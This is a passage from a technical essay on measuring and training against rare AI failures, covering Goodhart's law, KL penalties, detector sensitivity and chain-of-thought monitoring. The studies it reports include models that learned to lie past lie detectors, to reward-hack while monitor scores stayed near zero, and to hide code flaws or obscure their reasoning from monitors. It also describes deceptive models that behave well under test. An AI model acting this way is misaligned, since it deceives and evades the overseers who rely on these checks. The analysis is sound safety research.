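Rare failures would make this kind of search much slower. REUSE compares two versions on the examples where exactly one succeeds. Suppose a modification halves a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 by fixing half the failing prompts and breaking no others. If half of the 0.16% allowance goes to this comparison, the test needs at least 11 fixed prompts. A set of 220,000 test prompts would include that many only about half the time.

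### How much reused benchmarks overfit in practice

Studies of ordinary benchmarks have mostly found less overfitting than these theories allow. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 image and text classifiers to measure the effect of choosing training settings, such as the learning rate, on the test set. For each architecture, they tried 30 random settings and compared the one that scored best on the test set with the one that scored best on a separate validation set.

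Choosing settings on the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on a small test of paraphrase detection. The ranking of architectures hardly changed, and the best one was the same on all five benchmarks. In 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs there was no inflation, nearly always because choosing settings without the test set led to the same choice.

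Fregonara and colleagues also review earlier replications in which researchers collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, whose original test sets had been reused for years. Accuracy on the new images was 3% to 15% lower for CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% lower for ImageNet, mainly because they came from a somewhat different distribution. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same. One proposed explanation is that models trained on the same benchmark make very similar predictions, so selecting among them by test score is less affected by noise.

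This is good evidence that modest reuse rarely changes which model looks best on a benchmark with many errors. It is much weaker evidence about whether a rare failure rate is below a limit, because the noise is larger relative to the rate. A random search also doesn't learn from earlier results, unlike engineers who patch the failures they find. Fregonara and colleagues warn that adaptive methods could overfit more.

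### When a fitted model does the scoring

Splitting the data doesn't correct systematic errors in the scoring, such as those behind the false employment gains in the 2026 refugee simulation. In the same work, Bastani and colleagues show that if a fitted model predicts the outcomes, then on average

estimated performance = true performance + the model's average error on the choices being evaluated.

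Optimisation favours choices whose outcomes the model overestimates. If the model is too simple for the real pattern, refitting it on a new sample gives the same error, however much data there is. In an example from Bastani and colleagues, the true outcome rises in a straight line as a treatment increases from 0 to 0.99, then drops to zero at 1. A straight line fitted to unlimited random data is very accurate almost everywhere, but its highest prediction is at 1, where it predicts 99.5% of the true maximum and the real outcome is zero. Since the data are unlimited, a second line fitted to separate data would be identical. In another of their examples, the model is flexible enough, but the usual penalty on complexity causes a similar error.

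A learned detector creates the same risk. Held-out prompts can show that it rarely flags the tuned model's replies, but not whether the model has become safer or now fails in ways the detector misses. A detector can be very accurate on the old model's replies and still be wrong about the kinds of reply that tuning made common. Training a second detector on other replies from the old model may not help, because both could miss the same failures. HC-RLHF is exposed to this risk because it uses the same cost model to train and test the candidate.

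Bastani and colleagues recommend basing the evaluation on real outcomes and using the fitted model only to reduce noise. For a detector, this would mean having people label a random sample of the tuned model's own replies:

estimate = detector's flag rate on all replies + average of (human label − detector's flag) in the sample.

If the human labels are correct, this estimate is right on average however poor the detector is. But failures the detector misses affect the estimate only if they appear in the labelled sample, so the rule of three applies to the number of replies that people read. People would have to read about 30,000 unflagged replies and find no harmful ones to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 unflagged replies are harmful.

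## What goes wrong when a model is trained to lower the estimate?

A held-out test can reveal that training failed to make a model safer, but only after the training is over. Whether the training works depends on how accurate the estimate is for the models it produces along the way. Suppose a developer checks an estimator on 50 existing models and finds that it is never off by more than 20%. That check covers any of the 50 that the developer releases, but it doesn't cover a new model trained to lower the estimate.

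Each training step follows the gradient of the estimate, the direction in which small parameter changes alter it fastest. The estimate equals the true failure rate plus an error, so its gradient has two parts:

gradient of estimate = gradient of true failure rate + gradient of error.

The estimate is the true failure rate plus an estimation error, and training lowers the sum without distinguishing between the two. Even if the error is small on every model checked, its gradient can be steep, and training then quickly reaches models where the error is large.

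### How accurate the estimate has to be

Let q(m) be the true failure rate of model m and q̂(m) its estimate, and suppose the estimate is within e of the truth for every model that training can reach. Call the model with the lowest estimate w and the one with the lowest true failure rate b. Then

q(w) ≤ q̂(w) + e ≤ q̂(b) + e ≤ q(b) + 2e.

The first and last steps use the accuracy of the estimate, and the middle step holds because no model has a lower estimate than w. So the trained model is at most 2e worse than the best available model, or slightly more if training stops before reaching the lowest estimate.

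For rare failures, this guarantee is usually too weak to help. If the chat model's target failure rate is one in a million and e is one in 100,000, a model with an estimate of zero could still fail ten times as often as the target allows. If every reachable model failed less than once in 100,000 uses, an estimator that always returned zero would also satisfy the condition, but training on it would achieve nothing.

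A guarantee in terms of ratios is more informative. If the estimate is never wrong by more than a factor of c, the same argument shows that the trained model fails at most c² times as often as the best one. But the main forecasts by Jones and colleagues were off by a factor of about 50 on average. With c = 50, the guarantee would allow the trained model to fail up to 2,500 times as often as the best one.

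Establishing such accuracy for every reachable model is also hard. With the Bonferroni correction, 20 candidates need about 6 million clean outputs each to support a limit of one in a million. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, and covering all of them would take about 10¹⁶ clean outputs, or 30,000 years of the chat model's traffic. Trained networks overfit far less than this worst case allows, but a developer who counts on that is relying on experience with other models instead of a proof.

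### Goodhart's law in statistical form

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. To study it mathematically, researchers write the score that training raises as

score = real quality + error,

and ask what happens to real quality among models with ever higher scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where pushing the score further is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare.

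Suppose real quality has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error is independent of it. If the error has the same distribution, models that score above 10 have an average real quality of about 5, and those above 100 average about 50, because quality and error each contribute half of a high score. Now suppose instead that the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³. Models that score above 10 then have an average real quality of about 0.3, and those above 100 average about 0.03, because a single huge error is now by far the most likely source of a high score.

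The second kind of error is heavy-tailed, meaning its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results for independent errors. Real quality grows without limit as the score does if the error's tail is light enough, but returns to its starting level if the tail is heavy, an outcome the paper calls catastrophic Goodhart.

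Independence is a strong assumption, since an estimator may well make its largest errors on the least safe models. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop it in two cases. In the first, quality and error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. For each unit added to a high score threshold, average real quality rises by about

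(a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

In the outcome called benign, the score gradually stops showing which of the selected models is better, but their average quality keeps rising. This result requires quality to vary more than the error. If quality has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4 and their covariance is −1.5, the regression slope of quality on the score is −0.25, so selecting for higher scores makes models worse even though both distributions have light tails. This could easily happen to a developer who uses a noisy estimator to compare models with similar failure rates.

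In the second case, quality has an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, and heavy-tailed errors tend to be largest where quality is lowest. If the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², models scoring above 100 have an average quality of about 0.0001. With a lighter tail of 1/x³, the average is even lower, about 0.000001. The relationship between error and quality can therefore matter as much as how heavy the tail is.

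Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, add that training on a finite sample introduces another discrepancy, so overfitting can lead to the same outcomes. They conclude that the harmful form is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, and that developers need a principled limit on optimisation because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The theorems don't support conclusions that strong, because they cover particular distributions, and uncertainty about the error's tail isn't evidence that the tail is heavy. A developer can also look for the breaking point during training by having people label fresh outputs, at least while failures are common enough to count.

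### Why a penalty for changing the model may not help

Developers who train against a learned reward usually also penalise the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. The usual measure of that movement is the KL divergence,

KL = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where Q(x) is the probability of output x under the starting model and P(x) its probability under the new one. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, with β setting the strength of the penalty. The hope is that a model close to the original stays where the reward is still accurate.

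Kwa and colleagues prove that this fails if the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed. Their construction takes the replies with rewards above some high level t and raises their total probability to c/t, leaving the relative probabilities of all other replies unchanged. The average reward rises by at least about c, because a share c/t of the replies now earns more than t each. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

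(c/t) · ln(1/S(t)),

where S(t) is the original probability of a reward above t. For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the cost shrinks to zero as t increases. The table shows the KL divergence for c = 10.

| Reward level t | New share of replies above t | KL if S(t) = 1/t³ | KL if S(t) = e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
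| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the model in the last row behaves like the original in 99,999 out of 100,000 replies, so it is hardly any better, yet its average reward is at least 10 points higher. With the light tail, the KL divergence needed for the same gain stays at about 10. Kwa and colleagues show that, for light tails in general, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in reward.

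The penalty does little to stop rare failures from becoming more common. By the same arithmetic, raising a model's failure rate from one in a billion to one in 100,000 adds only about 0.00008 to the KL divergence.

The proof shows that such models exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, reward and KL divergence will more likely grow together, and real quality may grow too. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a set value, as some systems do. A model can then exploit the reward in more extreme ways only if it does so less often or gives up some ordinary quality, and giving up quality is a smaller loss once the reward is large.

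### Whether real rewards have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues also scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, one based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and the other the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The rewards looked approximately normally distributed, except that Starling's scores for random sequences were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A model that produced the best sequence 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points of average reward, with a KL divergence of more than 13.

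This is decent evidence that these two reward models don't permit the exploit in the proof. But 16,000 samples reveal little about outcomes much rarer than one in 16,000, so judging those again requires extrapolation. The search also covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. And a light-tailed reward suggests, but doesn't prove, that the error is light-tailed.

Light tails don't make a reward safe to optimise either. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that training against small reward models first raised quality, as measured by a more reliable judge, and then lowered it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are statistically dependent. In one of their examples, quality has a standard normal distribution, and the error is zero except when quality is between −1 and 1, where it is normal with a variance of 4. The score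 is right on average at every level of quality. But the largest errors occur in mediocre replies, so however strict the selection becomes, the average quality of the selected replies never exceeds 1.

### Rewarding the logarithm of the estimate

A failure rate lies between 0 and 1, so if the score is minus the estimated rate, errors in the estimate can't raise the score above zero. But this score barely rewards making rare failures rarer. Cutting the estimate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 raises the score by only 0.000009. The obvious remedy is to use −ln q̂, where q̂ is the estimate, because it gives the same reward for every tenfold reduction.

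This score has no upper limit. A model that fails once in a billion uses scores 20.7 if the estimate is accurate. A model that fails once in 1,000 uses scores 92 if the estimator wrongly returns 10⁻⁴⁰, and infinity if it returns zero. No realistic improvement in safety can raise the score that much, so the highest-scoring model is one whose failure rate the estimator greatly underestimates. The error in the score is the logarithm of the factor by which the estimate is too low. Samplers that return zero and methods that multiply many small probabilities can both make that factor enormous.

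A floor under the estimate caps the reward. If the developer counts every estimate below one in a million as one in a million, the score can't exceed 13.8. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but warn that clipping does damage where extreme values matter, as with a stock-trading agent's profits. A developer with a fixed target can ignore differences below it, so a floor at the target seems sensible. But the floor doesn't correct the estimate. The model that fails once in 1,000 uses would still get the top score, and making it safer wouldn't raise that score.

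### What training can exploit in each estimator

Plain sampling usually gives training a gradient of zero. At a failure rate of one in a million, a training step that tests 1,000 outputs has a 99.9% chance of finding no failures. The estimate is then zero and stays zero after a small change to the parameters, so the gradient is zero too. The problem can arise even for common events. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) explains that if a model always gives its top-ranked answer, its accuracy on a fixed set of examples changes only at parameter values where an answer flips. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere.

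Importance sampling gives a stronger signal, but only about the failures it samples. In the earlier example, chemistry questions added 1 in a million to the chat model's failure rate and legal questions added 5 in a million. Training against a sampler that draws only chemistry questions could bring the estimate to zero while the true rate fell only from 6 to 5 in a million.

The developer can update the sampler as the model changes, but then the search has to keep finding failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reports that searches over inputs often find no examples of the rarest targets, even when the model stays fixed. A model can therefore get a low estimate because its failures are hard to find, no matter how often they occur in use. The Alignment Research Center describes an extreme case in which a model behaves well until someone solves a particular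 cryptographic puzzle. Testers who can't solve the puzzle can't produce the input that triggers the failure.

When the forecast comes from a line fitted to the highest risk scores, training can lower it by making some prompts riskier. In the worked example of that method, the prompt at the one-in-100 level had a failure probability of one in a million, the prompt at the one-in-1,000 level had a failure probability of one in 10,000, and the line gave a forecast of 6.5% for the riskiest prompt in a million. Suppose training makes the one-in-100 prompt ten times riskier and leaves the one-in-1,000 prompt unchanged. The line becomes flatter, and the forecast for the riskiest prompt in a million drops to 0.9%, even though no prompt has become safer. A developer who trained the model to lower this forecast would be rewarding it for failing more often on moderately risky prompts.

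Methods that model the network's activations usually assume that some of its parts are independent, so training can exploit any correlation they leave out. Quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate the probability of the rarest events, but this bias may disappear during training because training selects for lower estimates.

In the Alignment Research Center's two-layer example, both layers compute the same yes-or-no function and always agree, but the layer-by-layer estimate of the probability that they agree is 0.5 instead of 1. Such errors multiply. Suppose a network computes 20 different functions like this one twice each, and fails when all 20 pairs agree. It fails on every input, but the layer-by-layer estimate of its failure rate is 2⁻²⁰, or just under one in a million, so it would appear to meet the chat model's target. Each further pair would halve the estimate. Whether gradient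 descent would ever build such a circuit is unknown, but training against this estimate would reward every step toward one.

### Giving the estimator as much information as training had

In the two-layer example, the estimate becomes correct if the estimator accounts for the repeated computation by treating the two answers as a single coin flip. The Alignment Research Center wants to make this work in general. Any structure that lowers the estimate got into the model through training, so a second computation that tracks the training should be able to record it.

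Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* turns this into a research goal called "train and explain". While one algorithm trains the model, another observes the process and writes an explanation of the structure that forms in the parameters. The explanation can be as large as the model and incomprehensible to people, because only the estimator has to use it. Two conditions apply:

- Producing the explanation takes at most a constant multiple of the computing time that training takes. If both take equally long, the total cost doubles.
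- Given the same computing time, the estimate is on average at least as accurate as one from random sampling.

An estimator that only matched sampling wouldn't be enough for rare failures, because sampling needs too many outputs to estimate their rates. The center hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do much better on trained networks, because they contain a lot of structure it can exploit.

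Observing training matters because the finished parameters may not reveal what happened during it. Suppose a training algorithm tries random parameter settings until it finds one with an unusually high failure rate. The resulting model has no special structure that explains its failures, but a record of the search would show that the algorithm chose it because it fails often. Most cryptographers also believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from running it. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account, gives this as a reason to monitor training instead of only inspecting the result.

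This approach also has a weakness that training can exploit if the explanation is incomplete. The estimator must never assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose its initial calculation predicts no failures, and it then runs the model on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and sees a failure every time. It should return 100/2ⁿ, which is practically zero when n is large, while sampling would return 1. The Alignment Research Center believes that a short explanation exists whenever a model really does fail every time, but until the estimator receives that explanation, its estimate can stay near zero when the true failure rate is 1.

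Training on the estimate also creates a circularity. The goal is for every training algorithm to have a suitable explaining algorithm, but a training algorithm that uses the estimate depends on the explanations. A new explaining algorithm might then assess the finished model correctly, even though training had exploited the old one.

Wu's thesis reports encouraging results from training small recurrent networks on a toy task using an estimate of this general type. The estimate was of the network's accuracy, calculated from its structure instead of from sampled examples. Training on it often produced more accurate networks than training on the standard loss, because the calculated estimate provided a useful gradient where sampled accuracy had none. However, the experiment estimated accuracy on a toy task rather than the rate of a rare failure, and such small networks have little room for hidden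 structure.

For larger networks, most of the plan is not yet done. During 2025 the center developed methods that it believes can compete with sampling for networks with random parameters, and made partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a pipeline whose last step would be training the model against the estimated probability of catastrophe, but says the center doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case of turning structure into usable explanations. According to *AlgZoo*, the center's collection of tiny trained networks, even matching sampling on one with 432 parameters would be "a major research breakthrough".

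## What if the detector misses some failures?

Even an estimator that never made an error would only measure the flagged rate, which depends on how good the detector is. If the test inputs match actual use and q is the true failure rate, then

flagged rate = s·q + a·(1 − q),

where the sensitivity s is the share of failures that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate a is the share of harmless outputs that it flags.

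### How false alarms hide a rare failure

Suppose the chat model fails in 0.01% of uses, or once in 10,000. Its detector catches every failure but also flags 0.1% of harmless replies. The flagged rate is

0.01% + 0.1% × 99.99% ≈ 0.11%.

The detector would flag 0.10% of the outputs from a model that never fails. By Miller's formula, a developer would need about 1.6 million outputs from each model to tell the two apart, compared with about 78,000 if the detector raised no false alarms.

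A developer who knows both error rates can solve the equation for q:

q = (flagged rate − a) / (s − a).

For rare failures, though, a small error in a can make the estimate badly wrong. If the developer believes that a is 0.10% but it is actually 0.09%, and the flagged rate is 0.10%, the corrected estimate is zero.

False alarms also cause training to reward the wrong changes. Fixing every real failure would lower the flagged rate by 9%, while removing half of the false alarms would lower it by 45% without fixing any failures. People can separate the real failures from the false alarms by reading the flagged replies, since one in 11 is a real failure. Missed failures are much harder to find, because they are scattered among all the replies the detector passes.

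### Trading one kind of failure for another

Sensitivity is an average over the kinds of failure a model produces, so it changes when the mix changes. Suppose the chat model has two kinds of failure, and each occurs once in 10,000 uses. The detector catches all of the first kind and 1% of the second, and raises no false alarms. The table compares two possible effects of training.

| Per million uses | Before training | First kind removed | First kind turned into the second |
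|---|---|---|---|
| True failures | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Flagged failures | 101 | 1 | 2 |
| Sensitivity | 50.5% | 1% | 1% |

Turning the first kind into the second cuts the flagged rate about fifty-fold but doesn't change the true failure rate. This lowers the flagged rate by 99 per million, while a real improvement would lower it by 100. Training on the flagged rate therefore rewards the two changes almost equally, and will tend towards whichever is easier to learn.

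Correcting for the detector's sensitivity doesn't help if the developer measured it before training. Dividing the new flagged rate by 50.5% gives about 4 failures per million, when the model produces 200. Measuring again would show that sensitivity had dropped to 1%, but the developer would first have to find some of the new model's failures without the detector.

### Can a very weak detector be enough?

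In the last column of the table, the detector still flags 2 replies in a million. If the estimator can measure a rate that low, training can keep reducing it, and the second kind of failure may become rarer too. The Alignment Research Center bases its case for weak detectors on this possibility.

The center mainly worries about a model that behaves well in tests so that it can cause harm later. Even if such a model is very good at recognising tests, it will sometimes mistake one for real use and attempt something catastrophic. A harmless model would hardly ever do so by accident, because catastrophic actions are complex. The detector should therefore flag the two models at different rates, even if it catches only a small fraction of the attempts. In one of the center's examples, an AI system guards a diamond, and a thief or the AI itself may tamper with the sensors. The detector might catch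 skilled tampering only once in a trillion times, but the center suggests that minimising the probability of detectable tampering could still produce a system that protects the sensors.

The detector would be a weaker AI system that the developer trusts. The developer could give it more time than the stronger model had, let it question that model and run experiments, and have it flag anything it doesn't understand.

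This argument becomes a guarantee if the detector catches every kind of failure with probability at least m. The flagged rate is then at least m·q, so

q ≤ flagged rate / m.

This limit depends on the detector's lowest sensitivity, m, rather than its average, because training can move failures towards the kinds that the detector catches least often. If m is 1%, the chat model's target of one in a million requires a flagged rate of at most one in 100 million. If m is one in a million, the flagged rate has to be at most one in a trillion. Supporting that claim with a clean test would take 3 trillion outputs, or about eight years of the chat model's traffic, so the developer would need an estimator that works without finding failures.

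Telling a deceptive model from a harmless one is easier. If the deceptive model attempts a catastrophe on one test input in 1,000 and the detector catches one attempt in a million, these catches add 10⁻⁹ to the flagged rate. The deceptive model's flagged rate is then about 1,000 times the harmless model's if the false-alarm rate is 10⁻¹², but only 1% higher if the false-alarm rate is 10⁻⁷, a difference few estimators could detect. The center names this problem as one of two ways the plan could fail.

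In a forum discussion of the proposal, a critic argued that if training against a detector fails because the detector isn't robust, training against an estimate of how often it fires should fail for the same reason. A respondent conceded that the detector must be reasonably robust, but argued that a one-in-a-million chance of catching any particular catastrophe could be enough.

The inequality supports the reply if the chance of detection is above zero for every kind of catastrophe and false alarms are even less likely. A detector that flags one output in a million at random also has a one-in-a-million chance of catching any given harmful output, but it is useless because it flags harmless outputs just as often. The small chance must also come from variation in the detector's results or the model's outputs. If the detector always gives the same result for the same output, and the model always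 produces the same harmful output, the chance of a catch is either 0 or 1.

The critic is right about failures that the detector has no chance of catching. For these, m is zero, so a flagged rate of zero puts no limit on the true failure rate. This is the other way the center says its plan could fail, because a deceptive model that knows of such actions could take them and still appear harmless. A developer also can't check by experiment that m is above zero. Confirming a one-in-a-million chance of detection would need millions of examples of a single kind of failure, and nobody can list every kind in advance.

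The center hopes to strengthen the detector by distinguishing actions that look harmless because they are harmless from actions that the model chose because they look harmless. It has given this lower priority than estimation, which it considers more likely to be the obstacle. I think that ranking is hard to defend for training, since better estimation can't make up for a kind of failure that the detector never catches.

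### What happened when researchers trained against detectors

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, deliberately gave undetected lies the highest reward. Each of their 65,000 examples paired a truthful reply with a deceptive one that contradicted information in the prompt. The lie detector used the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Simulated raters scored an undetected lie 2, a truthful reply 1 and a detected lie −1.

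With a fixed sensitivity s, a lie scores 2 − 3s on average, so lying should score better than honesty only if the detector catches fewer than a third of lies. But when Cundy and Gleave used GRPO, which has the model write its own replies and reinforces the ones that score well, the models mostly lied whenever the sensitivity was below about 70%. This is probably because training favoured lies that the detector caught less often, as in the two-failure example. Nearly all of these models' replies got past the detector used in training.

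The GRPO model lied less when the detector was more sensitive. Lies made up 8% of its replies at a sensitivity of 95%, compared with 93% at a sensitivity of 57%. DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of replies instead of the model's own attempts, led to 15% lies at a sensitivity of 82%.

A strong penalty on KL divergence also helped, bringing the share of lies close to zero when the detector's sensitivity was about 70%. Such a penalty does little to prevent rare failures, but it discourages frequent lying, which is a much larger change to the model. Raising the share of lies from 10% to 90% requires a KL divergence of at least 1.8.

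Cundy and Gleave recommend a sensitivity above 90%, a strong KL penalty, methods with little exploration, and a separate monitor that isn't used in training. Their evidence comes from one dataset and small models, and they are unsure whether it carries over to larger ones. It is also hard to show that a detector of rare failures meets the 90% standard. A developer with just 30 known failures could claim this with 95% confidence only if the detector caught all 30. Even the best of the three results above, a lie rate of 8%, is far above any rare-failure target.

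A low monitor score can also mean different things in different training runs. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write short programs. They counted a program as a hack if it passed the one test the model could see but failed at least one hidden test. Before training, they checked three monitors on 256 existing outputs, and each gave a hack a higher score than an honest attempt about three times in four. One monitor was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. The other two penalised the model for settling on its final answer early in its reasoning, and one was a version of the other that needed less compute. Zhou and Tao trained three models against each monitor, changing only the random seed.

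| Monitor used in training | Hacks among 128 final outputs, by run | Monitor score |
|---|---|---|
| Early-answer penalty, full version | 16%, 88%, 94% | median of zero in every run |
| Early-answer penalty, cheaper version | 9%, 13%, 93% | median of zero in every run |
| Probe | 95%, 96%, 97% | near zero in every run |
| None (one run) | 98% | not applicable |

For both versions of the early-answer penalty, the median score was the same whether the model hacked in about a tenth of its outputs or in nine-tenths. With the version that needs less compute, the run with the most hacking had the lowest average score. During training, the software applied the probe at a different position in the text from the one where Zhou and Tao had validated it, and the probe's score there was near zero from the first recorded step.

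Three runs per monitor are too few to tell which monitor is better, and Zhou and Tao used a weak KL penalty, a setting in which earlier work had found hacking to be common. But six runs are enough to show that the score can be near zero even when the model hacks almost constantly. The hidden tests could detect this with 128 outputs per run only because the failures were so common.

### The dispute over chain-of-thought monitors

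Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that this monitoring works best for harms that require complex reasoning and will miss harms that don't. In 2026 researchers disagreed about whether developers should ever train against what such monitors find.

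*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a forum essay, makes a tentative case for some training of this kind. Developers already train models on imperfect substitutes for good behaviour, such as human ratings of replies, and the essay quotes the researcher Neel Nanda's view that there is no fundamental reason to allow such training on outputs but forbid it on a model's internals. The essay also argues that combining different monitors may make them hard to evade. It describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide flaws in code. When they penalised the model using a monitor of only its outputs or only its reasoning, it used its reasoning to get past that monitor. When they used both monitors, its reasoning no longer helped it succeed without alerting the reasoning monitor.

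The essay argues that developers have better options than simply penalising whatever a monitor flags. They could fix the task that made cheating possible, or work out which principle the model broke and train it on that principle. The essay acknowledges that penalties can teach a model to misbehave less visibly, as OpenAI found in 2025 when it trained a coding model against a monitor of its reasoning.

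The main counterargument is that a monitor used in training stops being useful for measurement. Bronson Schoen, whom the essay also quotes, stresses the need for a detector that is never used in training. In the two-failure example, a reserve detector that caught half of each kind would flag 100 failures per million both before and after training, so the developer would know that the fifty-fold improvement wasn't real. This works only if the reserve detector doesn't share the first one's weakness.

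Matt MacDermott, also cited in the essay, compares two uses of the same detector. In his example, 10% of training methods produce an aligned model (one that behaves as its developers intend), and the detector is a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. If the developer discards every model that fails and tries another method, half of the models that pass are aligned. If the developer instead penalises failing the test during training, and the test is easy to get around, every model passes and only 10% are aligned. MacDermott partly assumes his conclusion by supposing that getting around the test is easier than becoming aligned.

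Even discarding has a cost, which *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* works out in a simple model. Let g be the chance that training produces an aligned model, d the chance of a misaligned one that the monitor can detect, and u the chance of a misaligned one that it can't. Removing the detectable ones without changing the balance between the other two raises the chance of an undetectable one from u to u/(g + u). With g = 50%, d = 40% and u = 10%, it rises from 10% to 17%, while the chance of an aligned model rises from 50% to 83%. Training against the monitor lowers the chance of an undetectable model only if it multiplies the ratio of aligned to undetectable models by more than

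1 + d/g,

which is 1.8 here. The more often the monitor finds something wrong, the more the training has to favour aligned models.

Nobody knows how to measure that factor reliably, and one commenter on the post recommends keeping monitors as far from training as possible. Another thinks it is reasonable to train on failures that are frequent and individually do little harm. That distinction seems right to me. When failures are frequent, people can read a modest sample of outputs to see whether the model has improved. When they are rare, the monitor may be the only practical way to find them, so losing it would be much worse.

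Developers have also trained on chains of thought by accident. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that graders had access to the reasoning in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's tests showed no clear loss of monitorability, though the company couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Anthropic made a similar mistake in 8% of training episodes for three models.

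Redwood Research, a safety research group, mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion, but pointed out that the tests could have missed an effect on rare statements. Suppose the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowered the score only in those episodes. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes, so the penalty would have applied in 1.5 of every 100,000. The training was so extensive that the model might still have learned to stop mentioning the goal, but an average measure of monitorability would hardly have changed. Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that the training suppressed this sort of evidence.

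The Frontier Model Forum recommends that, other things being equal, developers avoid training chains of thought to look nice. That may not be enough, since *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training against a monitor with access only to outputs can still make the reasoning less revealing. The researchers' summary, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, says that two countermeasures improved monitorability in two of three settings, with task performance as good or better. Redwood warns against focusing too much on accidental grading of the chain of thought, since this spillover from outputs, or training on text from older models, could plausibly do more damage.

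## Which training methods lower rare failures themselves?

Training can lower a rare failure rate directly only when failures turn up in the outputs it learns from. Suppose the chat model fails once in 100,000 uses, and each training step scores a batch of 1,000 replies. The chance that a batch contains no failures is

(1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a model on scores, makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In its simplest form, called REINFORCE, each step moves the parameters in the direction

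average of (r(x, y) − b) · ∇ ln p(y | x).

Here x is a prompt, y is a reply the model wrote to it, r is the reward, and b is a baseline such as the average reward. The gradient ∇ ln p(y | x) is the direction that makes y more likely. As Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, this update directly lowers the probability of a bad reply only if the batch contains that reply. Otherwise, the bad reply can become less likely only as a side effect, either because other replies become more likely and the probabilities must add up to one, or because the effect of training on similar replies carries over.

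The training signal weakens as failures become rarer. Suppose each failure in a batch leads to an update that lowers the failure rate by 10%. A tenfold reduction then takes about 22 failures. Going from one in 100,000 to one in a million would take about 8 million replies, and the next tenfold reduction would take about 80 million.

Zhao and colleagues observed this kind of slowdown in a tiny experiment. They trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, on the single prompt "This man is a" and limited its replies to two tokens, which let them calculate the exact probability that a reply contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning cut this probability quickly at first and then hardly any further.

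A larger penalty for failures doesn't restore the training signal. If the developer makes it 100 times larger, 99% of batches still contain no failures, and the rest produce very large updates. Zhao and colleagues add that punishing bad replies more heavily in the reward usually makes the average reply worse. Developers can instead make failures more common in the training data.

### Adversarial training and the failures its search misses

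Adversarial training does this by searching for inputs that make the model fail. It is closely related to training on an importance-sampling estimate, with p as the test distribution and the search as the proposal g. If f(x) is the probability that the model fails on input x, the gradient of that estimate is

∇q̂ = (1/n) · Σ [p(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)] · ∇f(xᵢ).

A training step down this gradient makes the model less likely to fail on the inputs the search found. Adversarial training usually leaves out the weights p/g, so an input that thousands of people send counts no more than one that nobody would type. That makes sense when the developer is worried about attackers, who choose inputs for their effect, but it is less suitable for failures in everyday use.

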